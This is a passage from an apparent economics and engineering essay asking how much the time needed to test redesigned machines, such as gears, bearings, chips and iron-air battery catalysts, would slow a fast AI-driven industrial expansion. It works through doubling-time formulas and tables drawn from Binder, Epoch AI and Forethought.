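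Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, also arrives at roughly a year in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), using a different method. He took US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another, replaced all the workers in his model with robots and computers, and calculated how fast the whole system could copy itself if it reinvested everything.

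Production today grows much more slowly in most categories. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, by Denain and Rivière (2026) for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that makers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, but the base was too small for that rate to be a reliable guide. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, was doubling every eight years. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the factories and mostly leave out robots that build robots, so their figures describe the years before Forethought's feedback loop takes effect.

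None of these estimates includes time for testing redesigned machines. Denain and Rivière count the qualification of precision equipment as part of setting up a factory, and Binder allows for installation and commissioning, but both mean new copies of existing designs. Testing affects Forethought's figures indirectly, because they draw on cost data from industries that tested their redesigns as they went. Most of those industries took years to double their output. If output doubled every six weeks, a year-long test would span almost nine doublings, and costs might fall less with each one.

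### Copying an approved design

Once a factory has qualified a machine and its manufacturing process, it can build a million copies without another life test. Binder's yearly doubling relies on this kind of growth, because he assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to automate the work.

The robots themselves are an exception, since buyers have to trust the first ones. Many industrial customers expect 99.99% reliability, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, because a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. The humanoid maker Agility has reached that level in some applications, but not with a general-purpose robot. If a typical stoppage lasts half an hour, 99.99% means one stoppage every 5,000 hours. Running sixteen robots for a month without a stoppage would demonstrate this with 90% confidence. Checking the joints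 for wear would take longer, but the first robot has to be qualified only once.

Each doubling also needs new factories, and a new factory needs some checking even if it makes an old product. Makers of chips and of composite aircraft parts, for example, repeat some of their tests at a new site. Suppose every new machine and building has to wait for a time W before it starts work. The machines at work today are then only those that existed W ago, and the doubling time rises from T to a longer time, T′:

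T′ = T × 2^(W/T′)

| Doubling time with no waiting | With a six-week wait | With a six-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.9 months | 15.7 months |
| 3 months | 3.9 months | 6 months |
| 1 month | 1.7 months | 3.4 months |

The more detailed model in Binder's series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives a similar result. A six-month wait for all equipment and buildings lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.58 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 10.5 to 14.3 months.

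A six-week check would therefore barely slow an economy that doubles every year, but if the economy doubled every month, the check would slow it by 70%. This assumes that the new factory makes the same product as the old one. If new sites often made slightly different machines, each might need nearly a full qualification, and copying would be almost as slow as redesigning.

Shortages can also force a maker to stop copying an existing design. A humanoid robot typically has 20 to 40 reducers, the gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that today's output of reducers would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if they took all of it. A robot maker that can't get enough reducers may switch to a different gear, and then has to find out how the new one wears.

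Testing could also slow growth in the energy supply. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Owners could then build more solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants to existing designs without new life tests. At today's costs, however, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. To grow faster, they would need cheaper designs, which they would have to test.

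### Redesigning while the fleet grows

Suppose designers start on the next machine as soon as they send the last one for testing. A machine that enters production today is then the design they finished Q ago, where Q is the testing time. If designs double in efficiency every D, the newest design is ahead of the one in production by a factor of:

gap = 2^(Q/D)

| Testing time, Q | D = 4 years | D = 1 year | D = 2 months |
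|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.09 | 1.4 | 8 |
| 2 years | 1.4 | 4 | 4,096 |

Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. At that pace, a six-month test leaves the newest design 9% to 41% more efficient than the machines the factories are building. If AI made engineering research very fast, the doubling time could fall far below that range, to something like two months, and the same test would leave the machines in production badly out of date.

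As long as D stays the same, new designs reach the factory as often as they would without tests, but six months later. The economy therefore reaches any given size at most six months late.

The delay from testing builds up if machines improve because there are more of them, as Forethought assumes. The table shows an invented example in which the fleet takes 12 months to double at first, and its growth rate can double after every three doublings, which is Forethought's figure for the economy as a whole. With testing, each better design is tested for six months before factories build it.

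| Fleet grows by | Month, without testing | Month, with six-month tests | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 36 | 36 | None |
| 64 times | 54 | 57 | 3 months |
| 512 times | 63 | 69 | 6 months |
| 4,096 times | 67.5 | 76.5 | 9 months |
| 32,768 times | 70 | 81 | 11 months |

Testing causes no delay during the first three years, because the factories are still copying the original machine. After that, the delay grows as a share of the elapsed time, because a smaller fleet reaches the next improvement later, and that improvement must then wait for its own test. Even so, after almost seven years the economy in this example is less than a year behind where it would be without testing.

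Failed tests would make this worse. If half of all designs fail, and each failure adds another six months, a successful design takes a year on average. With a D of one year, the gap rises from 1.4 to 2. Putting machines to work before their tests end would shrink the gap, but would risk building many machines with the same fault.

### Waiting for the last design's results

Designers can overlap their work only if they can improve a machine without knowing how the last one aged. A team that wants a lighter gear may first need to see where the present gear cracks. If every redesign depends on the life results of the one before, a generation cannot be shorter than Q, and the efficiency of the designs cannot double faster than:

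shortest D = Q × ln 2 / ln(1 + s)

If each generation of machines takes six months to test and is 20% more efficient than the last, efficiency takes at least 23 months to double. With a 50% improvement per generation, it takes at least ten months. Doubling every year, the fast end of Forethought's range, would require each generation to be 41% better than the last.

This limit is harder to escape than the gap in the overlapping case, because it slows the improvement itself. More engineers, robots or test stands help only if they make each step larger. They can do that to some extent by testing twenty variants of a gear at once and building the next generation from the best.

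Most redesigns depend only partly on earlier life results. The designer of a robot arm can improve its motor controls while the gears are still on test. Designers also seldom need the final result. If wear measurements after three weeks show which gear is better, or a program can predict its life from early readings, as some programs do for familiar batteries, a design generation can be as short as three weeks. Learning can also take longer than the test, because some faults escape it, as one kind of motor failure did in the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument's robots. Designers learn of these faults only after the machines have been at work for some time.

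### Which parts of a factory take long to test?

Many things in a factory fail immediately if they are wrong, so they can be changed every day. Others look sound for months before a flaw shows. The times in the table are rough estimates based on what makers of similar parts have found.

| Part of the factory | How a bad redesign shows itself | Shortest useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Software, floor layout, clamps that hold the work | Wrong or slow output | Hours to days |
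| Cutting tools and moulds | Wear during normal production | One tool's life, often days or weeks |
| Frames and brackets in familiar metals | Bending or fatigue cracks | Days to weeks, with calculation |
| Chips in control systems | Failures in a hot oven | About seven weeks |
| Batteries | Lost capacity | Days for a familiar chemistry, about 12 weeks for a new one |
| Bearings, gears and seals | Wear after long running | Weeks to months |
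| Furnaces and chemical vessels in new alloys | Creep or corrosion | Nine months to several years |

Joints are hard to test quickly in robots that run nonstop. A robot that works day and night runs for about 17,500 hours in two years, with no idle time that engineers could cut from a test. The fatigue life of a ball bearing falls with roughly the cube of its load, so a test at twice the normal load does the same damage in an eighth of the time, or about three months. But doubling the load may also squeeze out the oil film, and the bearing would then fail in a way it never would at work.

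A maker can leave the parts that take long to test as they are and redesign the rest. If the unchanged parts account for a tenth of a machine's cost, redesigning the rest can cut that cost almost tenfold. In Forethought's terms, that is enough for the growth rate to double about three times. If the unchanged parts account for half of the cost, the cost can at most halve.

Changing a factory's equipment can also change its products. A factory that adds another lathe of an approved type only has to show that it works within the same limits. But a faster curing oven or a new laser setting in a metal printer can alter the strength of every part made with it, so the factory may have to requalify products whose drawings have not changed. A new material takes even longer to qualify, because its maker has to start with long tests under mild conditions.

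Some of the largest possible gains would mean changing nearly every moving part. A reader who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated how fast a machine shop could reproduce, and his largest single gain came from making everything smaller. He argued that most industrial processes run five times as fast at a fifth of the size. Shrinking a whole factory would require a new round of life tests for its gears, bearings and tools. But part of the testing would speed up, because a machine that completes five times as many cycles a day reaches a million cycles in a fifth of the time.

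### Machines built to last a year

The minimum testing time depends on how long a machine has to last, and a fast-growing economy may not need its machines to last long. If a fleet doubles every T months, the share of machines older than age a is 2^(−a/T). Only about 3% are older than five doubling times, so the owner loses little if machines fail at that age. The table shows how long it takes to test for a lifetime of five doubling times with an acceleration factor of 10.

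| Fleet doubles every | Life needed | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 years | 6 months |
| 3 months | 15 months | 6.5 weeks |
| 1 month | 5 months | 15 days |

If testing always takes half of the fleet's doubling time, and efficiency doubles after every one to five doublings of the fleet, the newest design stays 7% to 41% ahead of the machines in production, however fast the economy grows. In the earlier example, the delay kept growing because the test still took six months as the fleet grew faster.

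The fourth part of Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, applies the idea of short-lived equipment to energy. He sketches solar panels, cables and batteries designed to last one year, instead of the 25 years typical of solar installations today. They need so little material that the energy system could double in ten days to a month, even after he allows for the factories and supply chain delays.

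His design also includes a part whose testing could cause delays. It relies on iron-air batteries for storage, which release energy as iron rusts and store it as the rust turns back into iron. The catalyst that helps oxygen react has to last a year, or 8,760 hours, but nobody has demonstrated it for more than hundreds of hours. Binder calls this the biggest open assumption in the storage system. With an acceleration factor of 10, testing a year's life would take about five weeks. A system that doubled every two weeks would grow sixfold in that time.

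An economy could build batteries with simpler catalysts while it tested the better one, then switch if that one passed. The simpler catalysts would return about 50% of the stored energy instead of about 55%, so the batteries would need about 10% more electricity to deliver the same amount. Many new materials probably have a proven substitute that is slightly worse, and for those, a long test delays only the improvement.

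This argument is weaker if makers cannot reach a factor of 10, and they may well fail to for machines that already run day and night. It does not apply to equipment that can kill people when it fails, because the share of old machines in the fleet does not matter in that case. It also works poorly for things that are expensive to replace, such as building foundations or long tunnels.

### Would something else slow growth first?

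Sceptics of explosive growth mostly point to limits other than testing. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a very preliminary paper, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that growth is held back by weak links, the tasks that have not improved. As machines get better at the tasks they already do, output depends more on these weak links, so further improvements help less. They estimate that the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if no more tasks had been automated after 1950.

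Parts that are slow to test could be weak links of this kind, since they hold back a machine whose other parts are improving quickly. But by the same estimate, most past gains came from giving machines new tasks. A machine that takes over a new task needs to be qualified once, and then factories can copy it, so testing slows this kind of growth less than it would slow growth from continual redesign.

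In reply to the general argument about weak links, Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow about 20-fold before it needed more workers. He agrees that this growth would take time. Starting from today's economy, he expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. A reader of his series suggested that advanced chip production might be the main bottleneck, though probably not one tight enough to prevent fast growth.

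Most tests could finish within these other delays. Denain and Rivière put the time to build a factory at six to nine months in China and at two years or more in most Western countries. A maker that finishes its design before construction starts can complete a six-month life test before the factory opens. Even a 26-month fatigue test like the 777's would fit within the four years that Binder expects electricity generation to take to double for the first time.

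Testing would become the longest wait if builders could finish a factory in weeks but the machines inside still had to last for decades. It could matter sooner if regulators required full qualification at every new site, or if early robots broke so often that buyers insisted on years of evidence. If robot makers' costs keep falling at the usual rate while output doubles every six months, that would be evidence that testing is not holding back redesign at that speed.
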